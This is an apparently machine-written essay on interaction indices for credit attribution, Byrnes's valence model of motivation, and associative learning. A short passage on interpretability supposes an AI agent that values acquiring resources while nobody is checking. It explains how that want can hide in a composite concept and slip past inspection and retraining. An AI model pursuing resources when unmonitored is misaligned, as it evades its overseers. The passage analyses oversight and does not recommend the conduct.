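The Banzhaf interaction index comes from the same axiom but starts from the Banzhaf value, which averages an ingredient's contribution over all subsets of the others instead of over all orders of arrival. The index is the unweighted average of I(S | T) over all backgrounds T. Neither the Banzhaf nor the Shapley interaction index satisfies efficiency. In the Shapley interaction index, the credits for single ingredients already add up to the whole value, so including the credits for pairs generally changes the total.

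The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg repair this. They keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of the largest size allowed and correct the credits of smaller sets. With k = 2, pair credits stay as they are, and each single credit becomes

φ(i) − ½ Σ SII(ij), summed over all other ingredients j.

Raising the limit from k − 1 to k adds a correction to the credit of every smaller set S. The correction is the sum of SII over all sets of size k that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number with index k − |S| (the sequence begins 1, −1/2, 1/6). When k equals the number of ingredients, the credits equal the joint terms.

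Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep all four axioms and add one they call interaction distribution. If the whole value comes from the joint term of one set, smaller sets inside it get no credit unless they have exactly k members. For the three-member toy estimate this selects a = 0 and b = 1/3. The index is

ST(S) = m(S) if S has fewer than k members, and

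ST(S) = (k/n) Σ I(S | T) / C(n − 1, |T|) if S has exactly k members,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For pairs, the second line has a simple reading. Let the ingredients arrive in random order, measure the pair's interaction on the background of those that came before both, and average over orders.

Tsai and colleagues start from prediction. A list of credits predicts the value of any set S as v(none) plus the credits of all the listed sets inside S. Their index, Faith-Shap, is the list with the smallest weighted squared error among those that are exact for the empty set and the full set. A set with s of the n ingredients has a weight proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]. With k = 1 this fit gives the Shapley value, and Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by such fits, only this one satisfies all four axioms. In joint terms it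 is

FS(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] × C(k, |S|) × Σ [ C(|U| − 1, k) / C(|U| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] × m(U),

where the sum runs over the sets U that contain S and have more than k members. For the three-member toy estimate with k = 2, this gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. A variant, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all subsets equally and gives up efficiency.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | What fixes the rule |
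|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | recursive axiom, starting from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | recursive axiom, starting from Banzhaf values |
| n-Shapley | yes | yes | correction of the Shapley interaction index |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | best weighted fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | yes | no | best fit with equal weights |

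With only two ingredients and k = 2, the only background for the pair is the empty one, so all six indices give the pair its joint term. In the both-needed game of R and E, that term is 10. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices also give R and E single credits of 5 each, bringing the total to 20, while the other four give them no single credits.

### Game 1: three ingredients and a bonus for having them all

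Dhamdhere and colleagues compare indices on the function

x1 + x2 + x3 + c · x1 · x2 · x3,

where each x is 1 if the ingredient is present and 0 if it is absent. Each ingredient is worth 1, and having all three brings a bonus of c. The joint terms are 1 for each ingredient, 0 for each pair and c for the trio. With k = 2 the credits are as follows.

| Index | Each ingredient | Each pair | Sum of all credits |
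|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | c/3 | 3 + c |
| Shapley interaction | 1 + c/3 | c/2 | 3 + 5c/2 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | 3 + c |

Dhamdhere and colleagues expect each ingredient to get 1 and the three pairs to share the bonus equally, which is what their index does. They object that the Shapley interaction index gives the pairs a total of 3c/2 for a bonus of c. The excess grows with the number of ingredients. If n ingredients are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/(n − 1), for a total of n/2.

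They also derive main effects for the Shapley interaction index, by subtracting half of an ingredient's pair credits from its Shapley value, and print the result as 1 − c/3. Their own definition gives something else:

(1 + c/3) − ½ (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

Adding up the credits confirms the correction. With 1 − c/6 they total 3 + c, the value of the full set, but with 1 − c/3 they total only 3 + c/2. The main effect therefore turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. The complaint still holds, since an ingredient that never lowers the value can get negative credit. It also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same 1 − c/6.

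Whether that is a fault depends on what the credits are for. Take c = 6, so that one ingredient is worth 1, two are worth 2 and all three are worth 9. Shapley-Taylor gives the correct value for a single ingredient but predicts 4 for a pair instead of 2. Faith-Shap predicts 0 for a single ingredient and 3 for a pair, an error of 1 each. Its squared errors add up to 6, compared with 12 for Shapley-Taylor. Shapley-Taylor is therefore better for finding what an ingredient does alone, and Faith-Shap is better for estimating the value of an arbitrary combination.

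Raising the limit to k = 3 makes the efficient indices agree. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all exactly recover an estimate in which no joint term involves more than k ingredients. All three therefore assign 1 to each ingredient, 0 to each pair and c to the trio. The Shapley interaction index still assigns c/2 to each pair, because its values do not depend on the limit.

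### Game 2: a majority of three

The second game is the parliament, where each pair of parties has a joint term of +1 and the trio has −2. With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and each individual party 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues think this is right, because a majority vote depends entirely on interaction.

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1 − 2/2 = 0 and the trio −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zero unexpected and the −2 hard to interpret. They also show that as players are added to the majority game, the sum of this index over all sets alternates in sign and grows without bound in magnitude, although the players always share a total value of 1.

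The recursive axiom defines the pair credit of A and B as A's Shapley value when B is always present minus A's Shapley value when B is always absent. If B is always present, either A or C suffices, and A's Shapley value is 1/2. If B is always absent, A and C are both needed, and A's Shapley value is again 1/2, so the pair credit is 0. The axiom can't distinguish these two games because it uses only differences between Shapley values, which are the same in both.

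The Shapley interaction index is again zero, because it gives equal weight to the interaction between A and B without C, which is +1, and with C, which is −1. Shapley-Taylor gives the +1 twice the weight of the −1, because C comes before both A and B in only a third of all orders, so its value is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A reader can't tell from either number that the sign of the interaction depends on C.

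Faith-Shap does no better here. With k = 2 it gives each party 1/3 and each pair 0, the same credits it would give an additive estimate in which every party is worth 1/3. This is the best fit available, but it shows no interaction. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves a general version of this limit, which is that Faith-Shap can answer every question about a family of estimates only if none of them has interactions among more than k ingredients. The paper suggests testing ordinary Shapley values by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, the Shapley values are generally trustworthy, and if it is much less accurate, they probably leave out too much.

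*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes a similar insensitivity in the Shapley value to the linearity axiom. Because the Shapley value is linear, adding a game whose Shapley values are all zero leaves every player's credit unchanged. With three or more players, however, the added game can change which order of introducing the players keeps the running value highest.

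Every index in the table is linear, so each has its own set of nonzero games to which it gives no credit at all. For example, suppose that three ingredients are worth −1 in any pair and 0 in every other combination. Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 then gives zero credit to every ingredient and every pair. Linearity is only part of the reason. Three ingredients take seven numbers to describe, and there are only six credits, so any reasonably smooth rule, linear or not, would give the same credits to some different estimates.

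### Game 3: eleven people and a task that needs two

Tsai and colleagues designed a game to show the weakness of the older indices. Eleven people can work on a task that takes at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair on the team loses p through poor cooperation. A team of s people is therefore worth

s − p × s(s − 1)/2 if s is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 2 the indices give these credits.

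| Index | One person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | One person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| n-Shapley | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

For p = 0.1, the same two people count as complements, neutral or rivals depending on the index. Tsai and colleagues argue that each person's credit should be close to 1 and each pair's credit close to −p, which favours Faith-Shap.

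The indices disagree because a pair's interaction depends on the background, and they weight the backgrounds differently. With nobody else on the team, the interaction is 2 − p, because two people can start a task that neither could start alone. With one other person it is −1 − p, because any two of the three could have started it. With two or more others it is −p. Every index therefore gives the pair a constant minus p, and the constant depends only on the weight the index puts on backgrounds of zero or one other person.

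| Index | Weight of empty background | Weight of backgrounds with one person | Pair's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 10/55 | 9/55 | 0.2 − p |
| Shapley interaction | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0.1 − p |
| Faith-Shap | 1/22 | 9/110 | 0.009 − p |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/512 | 9/512 | −0.014 − p |

If p were 0.15, Shapley-Taylor would give the pair an interaction of +0.05, meaning the two are complementary, while the Shapley interaction index would give −0.05. More generally, Shapley-Taylor's weights shrink steadily as the background grows, the Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally, and Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index give the most weight to medium-sized backgrounds.

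The interaction is strongly positive for someone deciding whether to begin the task with two people and negative for someone adding two people to a team of nine, so no single number is right for both decisions. Expecting −p is natural for a team that is already running, but it ignores the start-up requirement, which is as much a part of the game as the friction.

Faith-Shap has a stronger case as a predictor. With p = 0.2, a team of five is worth 3. Faith-Shap predicts 2.86, n-Shapley values predict 1.5 and Shapley-Taylor predicts 0. Shapley-Taylor gives only zeros because nobody produces anything alone and the full team of eleven is worth 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, so there is no value to divide among the pairs. Faith-Shap was likely to predict best because it optimises closeness of fit. However, it assigns 0.95 to each person, although a person working alone produces nothing.

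Tsai and colleagues also give an example in which the signs go the other way. Eleven family members can each manage a wind turbine that earns 3. The family already owns one, so a single manager has no building costs, but x managers, for x of 2 or more, must spend x + 2 log(x + 1). The interaction of a pair is about −4.2 on the empty background, where the free turbine is lost, and positive on every other. Shapley-Taylor gives the pair −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index −0.12, while Faith-Shap gives +0.07 and the Banzhaf index +0.09. (The printed value function adds the logarithm where the cost requires subtracting it, but the printed credits match the cost.)

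Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to these and related scores, offer a better description of such games. They sort the scores, which they call power indices, by whether they credit single players, groups treated as units, or numbers of players. The third kind suits the eleven-person task because only the size of the team matters. The size-based version of the Shapley value is the average change in value when a team grows from c − 1 members to c. For p = 0.2 the changes are

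0, 1.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −1.0.

These eleven changes describe the game completely and show where adding a player stops helping and starts to hurt. In any game whose value depends only on the number of players, the Shapley interaction index uses only the first and last changes. It gives each pair the last minus the first, divided by n − 1, which here is (−1.0 − 0)/10 = −0.1.

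One of the guide's principles, success, requires that at least one player get a nonzero score unless the game is zero everywhere. The Shapley value violates this principle in the eleven-person task with p = 0.2, where everyone gets 0 although a team of five produces 3. Naudot and colleagues show that this can't happen when adding a player never lowers a team's value.

Group scores carry a different risk. Naudot and colleagues warn that a group may score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. R and E score 10 as a group in all three games in which they have equal Shapley values. An analyst who merges two concepts to avoid dividing credit between them therefore still doesn't know whether they interact.

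### Credit with a direction

A pair credit is one number for two ingredients, so it doesn't show which of them affects the other's contribution. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) propose a measure of this in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. They start with any method that credits single ingredients, and record ingredient i's credit when i is present with each possible subset of the others. These credits form a new game in which the others are the players. The Shapley value of j in this game is the meta-attribution from j to i, the amount by which j raises or lowers i's credit. The meta-attributions to i, plus i's credit when alone, add up to i's ordinary credit.

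In the parliament, A's Shapley value is 0 when A is alone, 1/2 when one other party is present and 1/3 when both are. If B arrives before C, it raises A's credit by 1/2. If it arrives after C, it lowers A's credit by 1/6. The average, 1/6, is the meta-attribution from B to A and, by symmetry, from A to B. Their sum, 1/3, is the pair's Shapley-Taylor credit. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this equality always holds when the underlying method is the Shapley value. This gives Shapley-Taylor some support that doesn't depend on the interaction distribution axiom, since applying the Shapley value twice produces the same pair credits.

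With Shapley values, however, the two directions are always equal, so the arrows add nothing to the pair credit. The directions differ for methods that track the estimate as concepts go gradually from absent to present. For example, let f = x1 + J, where J = x1 · x2². Integrated gradients, which follows the same small-step path as the rule applied earlier to 10 × r × e², again splits the credit one-third to two-thirds, with an effect of J/3 from x2 to x1 and 2J/3 from x1 to x2. The direction comes from the shape of the estimate at intermediate amounts, so concepts that can only be present or absent have no such direction.

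For prompts to Google's language model Gemma 3, Baniecki and colleagues used a method that traces credit backwards through the network. In a medical prompt, "pulmonary" had more credit when "embolism" was present, but removing "pulmonary" would have raised the credit of "embolism". They describe this analysis as a qualitative look at a few prompts. Such effects show only that one word changes how much credit the method assigns to another, which need not match any process inside the model in which one word acts on the other.

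### Telling a substitute from a switch

*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives the usual interpretation of a pair credit's sign. Roughly, a positive index means the estimate behaves like a minimum, so both ingredients must be good, and a negative index means it behaves like a maximum, so one good ingredient is enough. R and E fit this interpretation, since the credit is +10 in R, where both ingredients are needed, and −10 in E, where either is enough.

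Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives a counterexample that needs only two features, each equally likely to be high or low. Absent features take their average effect. Suppose first that the output is 1 if either feature is high, and both are. The interaction is

1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.

Now suppose that the output is 1 only if both are high, that feature 1 is high and that feature 2 is low. The interaction is

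0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

In the either-or case, feature 2 makes feature 1 unnecessary by having the same effect, whereas in the both-needed case, feature 2 switches feature 1 off. An overseer would want to treat the two cases differently, because removing a substitute leaves the value unchanged, while changing the switch restores the other feature's effect.

Oh separates them with three quantities for each feature. The standalone effect is what the feature adds to the background, the in-context effect is what the prediction loses when the feature goes, and the remaining effect is what all the other features do without it. Each feature then gets one of six labels:

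- inactive, if it has no relevant effect alone or in context;
- standalone, if its effect is about the same in both;
- amplified, if the other features strengthen its effect;
- reversed, if they change its direction;
- redundant, if they weaken it and by themselves reproduce at least half of the lost effect;
- gated, if they weaken it without reproducing the effect.

In both of Oh's examples, feature 1 has a standalone effect of +0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. The examples differ in the effect of feature 2 alone. In the either-or case it raises the output by 0.25, which makes feature 1 redundant. In the both-needed case it lowers the output by 0.25, and feature 1 is gated.

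Oh tested the labels on three kinds of trained model, using synthetic data with known labels. A labeller that used only n-Shapley credits for feature 1 and for its pair with feature 2 got none of the redundant or gated cases right, as one would expect from the −0.25 example. Oh's method got 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. Applying its rules to the Shapley credits, with the summed credit of the other features as the remaining effect, gave similar or better overall accuracy (84% to 91%, against 86% to 88% for Oh's method). The full set of Shapley credits therefore contained the information missing from the pair's credit.

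The labels also distinguish between features that receive similar single credits. In four real data sets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley values had different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, and its interaction with the patient's other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

The taxonomy, though, uses only a feature's effect when it is alone and its effect when all the other features are present. In the parliament with all three parties present and an empty chamber as the background, adding any one party to the empty chamber changes nothing, and neither does removing one from the full chamber. The taxonomy therefore labels all three parties "inactive". Each person in the eleven-person task gets the same label when p = 0.1, because one person alone produces nothing and teams of ten and eleven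 are both worth 5.5.

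## Liking the thought of an enemy's defeat

Unlike the games so far, a brain doesn't come with a list of components, so whether its value estimates count as additive depends on the list an analyst draws up. This matters for a theory of motivation by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, in which the brain scores a thought roughly by adding up scores for its pieces. Byrnes raises the most awkward counterexamples himself.

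### Thoughts, pieces and valence

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out more or less random. Genes specify the circuits of the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the innate drives that make pain bad and make food good for a hungry person. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this division as a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature. Byrnes studies the brain because of AI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is more powerful than language models, and he thinks someone may one day build machines that work similarly.

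In the model Byrnes introduces in his *Valence series* (2023), one part of the brain, the Thought Generator, produces a thought such as "I could open the window right now", and another part assigns it a valence, which is a single positive or negative number. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and the person probably gets up. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in the same direction while things go well and otherwise tumbles off in a new one.

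Valence belongs to a thought, not an action. Someone may like the thought of going to the gym to keep a New Year's resolution, but dislike the thought of going to a loud, cold, smelly gym. The action is the same, but the two thoughts contain different concepts.

In *Valence & Normativity*, the next post in the series, Byrnes (2023) proposes that valence is roughly linear over the pieces of a thought. For example, when you think of a teddy bear on your bed, the thought's valence combines your brain's valences for this particular bear, for teddy bears in general, for things on your bed, for fuzzy things, and so on. How much each piece counts depends on what you are paying attention to.

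He calls the result "some kind of weighted average". Taken literally, an average is not additive. Pieces worth 10 and 2 average 6, so the second piece would lower the score of a thought that it would raise if it were simply added. Elsewhere Byrnes describes a big table that assigns good or bad vibes to the pieces and adds them up, which is an additive rule:

valence = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here aᵢ is how active concept i is in the thought, and wᵢ is the weight the brain has learned for it. In the thought of fetching and eating candy, eating candy contributes a positive amount and, if the person is tired, standing up contributes a negative amount. The Thought Generator judges whether the plan will work, so the scoring part doesn't have to. The more firmly a person expects to be eating candy soon, the more active that concept is and the more it adds to the score.

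### The disliked concept that pushes the wrong way

Byrnes's main counterexample is a person who supports Israel and thinks "I will fight against Hamas". Thinking this requires the brain to activate the concept of Hamas, which has a negative weight for that person. The linear model therefore scores the thought lower the more the person dislikes Hamas, but in reality, stronger dislike makes the thought more appealing.

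Giving "defeat" a large positive weight would not fix the model, because it would then predict that the thought of a friend's defeat is also attractive. Suppose a person's valences for four thoughts are these.

| | Enemy | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | −6 | +6 |
| Loses | +6 | −6 |

No weights for "enemy", "friend", "wins" and "loses" can produce this table. The thoughts "enemy wins" and "friend loses" together contain each of the four concepts once, and so do "enemy loses" and "friend wins". A linear model must therefore give the two pairs the same total, but the totals are −12 and +12. Changing the scale does not help, because replacing "wins" with "loses" raises the valence for an enemy and lowers it for a friend.

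Single-concept credits would also fail to show the interaction. If "friend wins" is the baseline, the two changes are from friend to enemy and from winning to losing. Either change lowers the valence by 12 if made first and raises it by 12 if made second. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, although the interaction is 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24.

Byrnes points out that grammar produces many similar cases. Someone who hates X will like the thoughts "X is about to end", "X is false" and "I'm opposed to X", and someone who loves X will dislike them. "About to end" makes the thought of a toothache better and the thought of a holiday worse, so it can't have a fixed weight. It acts more like multiplication by a negative number. "I'm gonna avoid traffic" is another case, since the plan is attractive but seems to contain an unattractive concept.

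### A separate concept for the enemy as a target

Byrnes's original reply was that the thought contains a different concept. Plain "Hamas" has a negative valence for the person in his example, but "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" has a strongly positive one. If the plain concept has a valence of −4 and the composite concept +10, the thought of fighting the enemy has a valence of +6, which is consistent with a linear model.

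A reader objected in the comments that this is post hoc, since Byrnes constructs a new family of concepts to fit the linear model once a counterexample turns up. The reader saw little reason given to think that such a family always exists, and asked how a person comes to have a privileged set of concepts that explains their valences. Another reader saw no reason to expect linearity and suggested that the brain might simply learn a function that gives "I will fight against X" the opposite valence to X.

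Byrnes wrote that he had deliberately not justified the claim, that the first reader had "every right to be skeptical", and that little in the series depended on it apart from a discussion of brainstorming. He would bet on at least a weaker version, that valence is approximately linear under certain circumstances. Before saying more, he planned to wait until someone else published a correct and detailed model of concepts in the cortex. He did not want to hasten that, and he still says that parts of the answer are probably "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread. This may be a sound policy for someone worried about brain-like AI, but the reader's question is still unanswered.

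### Guesses and overrides

In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage to separate the actual valence, which determines whether a thought is kept or dropped, from the valence guess, the brain's learned estimate of the actual valence about to follow. He now claims rough linearity only for the guess. He feels strongly about this for neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons that he does not explain in the post. Only the guess is strictly a learned value estimate, since the actual valence is partly built in.

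The guess and the actual valence are often equal. When a cold person goes upstairs to get a sweater, nothing good has happened yet, so the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own and copies the guess, which is positive because the person is thinking about the sweater. Once the sweater is on, an innate circuit that responds to warmth sets the valence directly. A stubbed toe also overrides the guess, but makes the valence negative. During an override, the actual valence need not be linear in anything, and Byrnes thinks overrides explain how he can enjoy the thought of his enemy's defeat.

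Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit that could do this. Innate detectors for faces, voices and so on switch on a signal that one is thinking of another person. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so the steering subsystem can treat whatever feeling the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's. The brain then responds with compassion if it likes the person and with spite or schadenfreude if it hates them. The simplest formula for such a response is a product:

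valence = 6 × (liking for the person) × (how the person feels).

With each factor equal to +1 or −1, this exactly reproduces the table of four thoughts. The interaction is built into the innate drive, and the learned guess can stay linear. Byrnes says his confidence falls as the paper goes on. He is very confident in the innate detectors, but calls his specific examples of social instincts, including the spite circuit, speculative and "oversimplified at best". His main reply to the enemy counterexample therefore rests on one of the less certain parts of his theory.

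The reply also has a problem that more neuroscience would not remove. The guess learns from the actual valence. According to Byrnes, if a thought has always had a certain valence, the learning algorithm starts to guess that valence for it. But a guess that is linear in "enemy", "friend", "wins" and "loses" can't learn the four values in the table, however often overrides supply them. If the four thoughts are equally common, its best fit is 0 for each thought.

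This matters whenever a person has to work towards the enemy's defeat. Take a campaign volunteer who knocks on doors all afternoon to see a hated candidate lose. By analogy with the stairs, a positive guess should keep her going, but her thought contains the hated candidate. One possibility is that the spite circuit keeps overriding the guess, which it can do because thinking about a person is enough to switch it on. The other is that her brain has a concept for "that candidate losing" with a positive weight of its own, which again raises the question of where the composite concept came from.

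### Picturing the clear road

Byrnes explains the appeal of avoiding traffic differently. Someone who plans to avoid traffic is probably imagining driving quickly along clear roads, not sitting in a jam. Clear roads are attractive, so the plan's appeal needs no further explanation. In other cases, a person may alternate between imagining the bad thing, which brings anxiety, and thinking that it won't happen, which brings relief. Byrnes suspects that innate drives produce the relief, but is not sure of the details.

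The reframing would also help with planning. In Byrnes's model, the brain tends to drop negative thoughts, which makes it hard to plan against a bad outcome while thinking about it. Someone who hates the idea of the enemy winning the war can instead think about the enemy being defeated, and keep brainstorming.

If Byrnes is right about the road, the words of a sentence are a poor guide to the concepts in the thought. Breaking "avoid traffic" into "avoid" and "traffic" would divide credit between two concepts, one of which may not be active at all. This reply has an advantage over positing a composite concept, because one could in principle check whether the brain represents traffic during the thought.

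### Any estimate is linear in some vocabulary

Joint terms let us state the reader's objection exactly. The value of any subset is the sum of the joint terms for the combinations it contains. If each of the seven combinations of three ingredients counts as a concept, with its joint term as its weight, the estimate is therefore linear. This is true of the parliament and the both-needed game, and it would be true of three-ingredient scores picked at random, so any set of scores is consistent with the claim that valence is linear over some set of concepts.

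A well-chosen concept can give the same valences with fewer ingredients. Suppose the person who hates the enemy has a single concept, "things go well for my side", which is active when the friend wins or the enemy loses. The valence is then −6, plus 12 if the concept is active. This description has one ingredient and no interaction, whereas the same four valences had an interaction of 24 when the ingredients were friend or enemy and winning or losing.

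Changing the concepts can also create an interaction where there was none. Suppose a party is worth 5 for each of two friends, Ann and Bob, who comes. In terms of "Ann is there" and "Bob is there", the value is additive. But we can also describe the same parties by "Ann is there" and "exactly one of them is there". If neither concept applies, the party is empty and worth 0. If only the first applies, both friends are there and the party is worth 10. If only the second applies, Bob has come alone and the party is worth 5. If both apply, Ann has come alone and the party is also worth 5. The interaction is now 5 − 10 − 5 + 0 = −10, although the parties and their values are the same.

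Linearity is therefore an empirical claim only if something other than the valences fixes the vocabulary of concepts. In Byrnes's theory, the Thought Generator learns mainly by predicting sensory input, so the concepts it forms that way could serve as the vocabulary. The claim that the valence guess is linear in those concepts could be false. No brain can hold a separate concept for every combination, so the guess for a new combination should be the sum of the valences of its parts. It should depart from that sum only after the brain has formed a concept for the whole, which theorists of animal learning call a unique cue.

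This vocabulary is less independent than it looks, because the Thought Generator also receives a copy of the valence signal and learns to predict it. A thought can therefore contain an imagined valence, which Byrnes says can influence the real one. If "this will feel wonderful" can be a piece of a thought, a linear guess needs only one weight, on that piece, to reproduce any pattern of likes and dislikes that the Thought Generator can predict.

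People also adjust their concepts to fit their judgments. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is sure that religion is good and says that a bad case isn't really religion. He and a friend mostly agree on specific questions of economic policy, although "capitalism" has a positive valence for Byrnes and a strongly negative one for the friend. They disagree about what counts as capitalism about as much as they disagree about whether it is good. Someone who compared only their weights on "capitalism" would expect them to disagree about policy.

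Nobody can yet list the concepts in a human brain, so the linear model is hard to test there. In an artificial network, researchers can try different sets of units and measure how much the interactions change.

### Looking for a want among its parts

The earlier agent, which gives a plan 0 for acquiring resources (R) alone, 0 for nobody checking (E) alone and 10 for both, might have only these two concepts and a rule that combines them nonlinearly. Or it might have a linear rule and a third concept, "resources while unchecked", with a weight of 10, while R and E have weights of 0. Both versions give the same scores for all four combinations of R and E.

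The linear agent's wants are a list of weights, but this makes them easier to inspect only if the overseer and the agent use the same list of concepts. An overseer who looks up "resources" and "nobody is checking" finds that both have zero weight, because the want is listed under another concept, which the overseer didn't think of and which may have no short name in English.

Retraining a part has a similar weakness. Suppose engineers train the linear agent to dislike acquiring resources, which lowers the weight on R from 0 to −3. In tests with R alone, the agent now avoids acquiring resources, so the retraining seems to have worked. But the unchecked plan still scores 10 − 3 = 7. To bring that score down to 0, the engineers would have to lower the weight on R to −10, and the agent would then also avoid acquiring resources for legitimate purposes. Changing the weight of the composite concept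 would solve the problem without this side effect, but the engineers would first have to find that concept.

If the agent learns as Byrnes describes, the valences of the parts may not stay at 0. When one thought has often led straight to another, the learning algorithm moves the valence of the first towards that of the second. An agent that regularly went from "nobody is checking" to "resources while unchecked" would come to like the thought of nobody checking, and a test of that concept alone might eventually detect this. It is unclear how strong the effect would be, and there would be no effect if the agent stopped learning before the two thoughts had often occurred together.

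The weights also don't include whatever innate drives contribute. Byrnes now thinks an innate circuit produces the pleasure in an enemy's defeat. If so, someone who could read every learned weight in a person's brain might find a negative weight for the enemy and none for the enemy's defeat.

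## Compounds and bundles that animals and people learn to value

Byrnes's linear claim would be easier to test if the ingredients were known in advance. In animal learning experiments, the experimenter chooses the ingredients, usually lights, sounds or pictures, and decides what reward follows each combination.

In positive patterning, a rat gets food after a compound of a light (A) and a tone (B), but not after either alone. In negative patterning, it gets food after either alone but not after the compound. If food counts as 1 and no food as 0, positive patterning is the both-needed game, with a joint term of +1. Negative patterning has a joint term of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is more negative than in the either-suffices game because adding B to A removes A's value.

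### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns from each trial. Every cue has an associative strength V, which measures how strongly the animal expects food when it meets that cue. When several cues come together, the animal's expectation is the sum of their strengths. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

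ΔV = α β (λ − ΣV).

λ is the trial's outcome (1 for food, 0 for none) and ΣV is the summed strength of the cues present, so the term in brackets is the animal's prediction error. α is larger for more noticeable cues, and β is a learning rate that can depend on the outcome.

Because all the cues on a trial share one error, any strength one cue gains leaves less for the others to gain. Suppose food always follows AB, and A and B never appear apart. If the two cues are equally noticeable, they rise together until each has a strength of 1/2. If A is three times as noticeable as B, they end at 3/4 and 1/4, the same split as a weighted Shapley value with weights 3 and 1. If the animal first learns that A alone brings food, A already has a strength of 1 when B is added, so the error is zero and B gains no strength. Psychologists call this blocking. The compound is worth 1 in all three cases, so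 how the animal divides credit depends on its training history as well as on the rewards.

Now take a patterning task in which A, B and AB appear equally often and the learning rates are equal. Over one round of trials, A's strength changes in proportion to its error when alone plus its error in the compound. Learning settles when these cancel. A and B play the same part, so they have the same strength V, and

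(λ₁ − V) + (λ₂ − 2V) = 0, which gives V = (λ₁ + λ₂)/3,

where λ₁ is the reward for a single cue and λ₂ the reward for the compound. In positive patterning λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 1. In negative patterning it is the other way round. The sum is 1 in both, so in both tasks each cue settles at 1/3 and the compound at 2/3.

An animal that learned this way would end up with the same expectations after positive and negative patterning, which are opposite tasks. In positive patterning the expectations are in the right order, and a rat that approached the feeder only when its expectation passed 1/2 would always respond correctly. In negative patterning a rat following the same rule would approach after the compound, which never brings food, and stay away after the single cues, which always do.

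Adding the cues' strengths can produce negative patterning if the cage itself counts as a cue, since it is present on every trial and sets the baseline. If the cage had a strength of 2 and A and B each had −1, the total would be 1 for either cue alone and 0 for the compound, as negative patterning requires. But the rat would then expect food most strongly in the empty cage. No food arrives there between trials, so the cage loses its strength and the totals no longer fit the pattern.

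### A cue that only the compound has

*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* points out, in discussing the limits of the summing rule, that animals and people learn negative patterning. Wagner and Rescorla kept the rule but supposed that a compound contains an extra cue, X, which is absent when A or B comes alone. X might be the way the tone sounds while the light is on.

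Adding the unique cue X, whose strength is the joint term, allows all the errors to reach zero. In positive patterning, A and B settle at 0 and X at 1. In negative patterning, A and B settle at 1 and X at −2, so the compound's value is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The model takes time to solve negative patterning. Suppose αβ is 0.1 for every cue. The compound's strength at first rises faster than that of A or B, because it adds the gains of both. It peaks a little below 0.5 after about seven rounds of the three trial types, and the strengths of the single cues exceed it only after a dozen or so rounds. Positive patterning has no such reversal. The model therefore predicts that an animal learning negative patterning will at first respond more to the compound than to either cue alone, an error that would be permanent under the summing rule.

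*SSCC TD*, which builds unique cues into a reinforcement-learning model, lists later variants in which a compound either suppresses or replaces part of what its members would activate alone. Almost all theorists of associative learning now accept that a cue activates something different when it appears with other cues than when it appears alone. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* says that the field never really settled which percepts count as elements, and recommends treating "elemental" as a relative term. The vocabulary problem in Byrnes's theory therefore predates it.

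### Values for whole patterns

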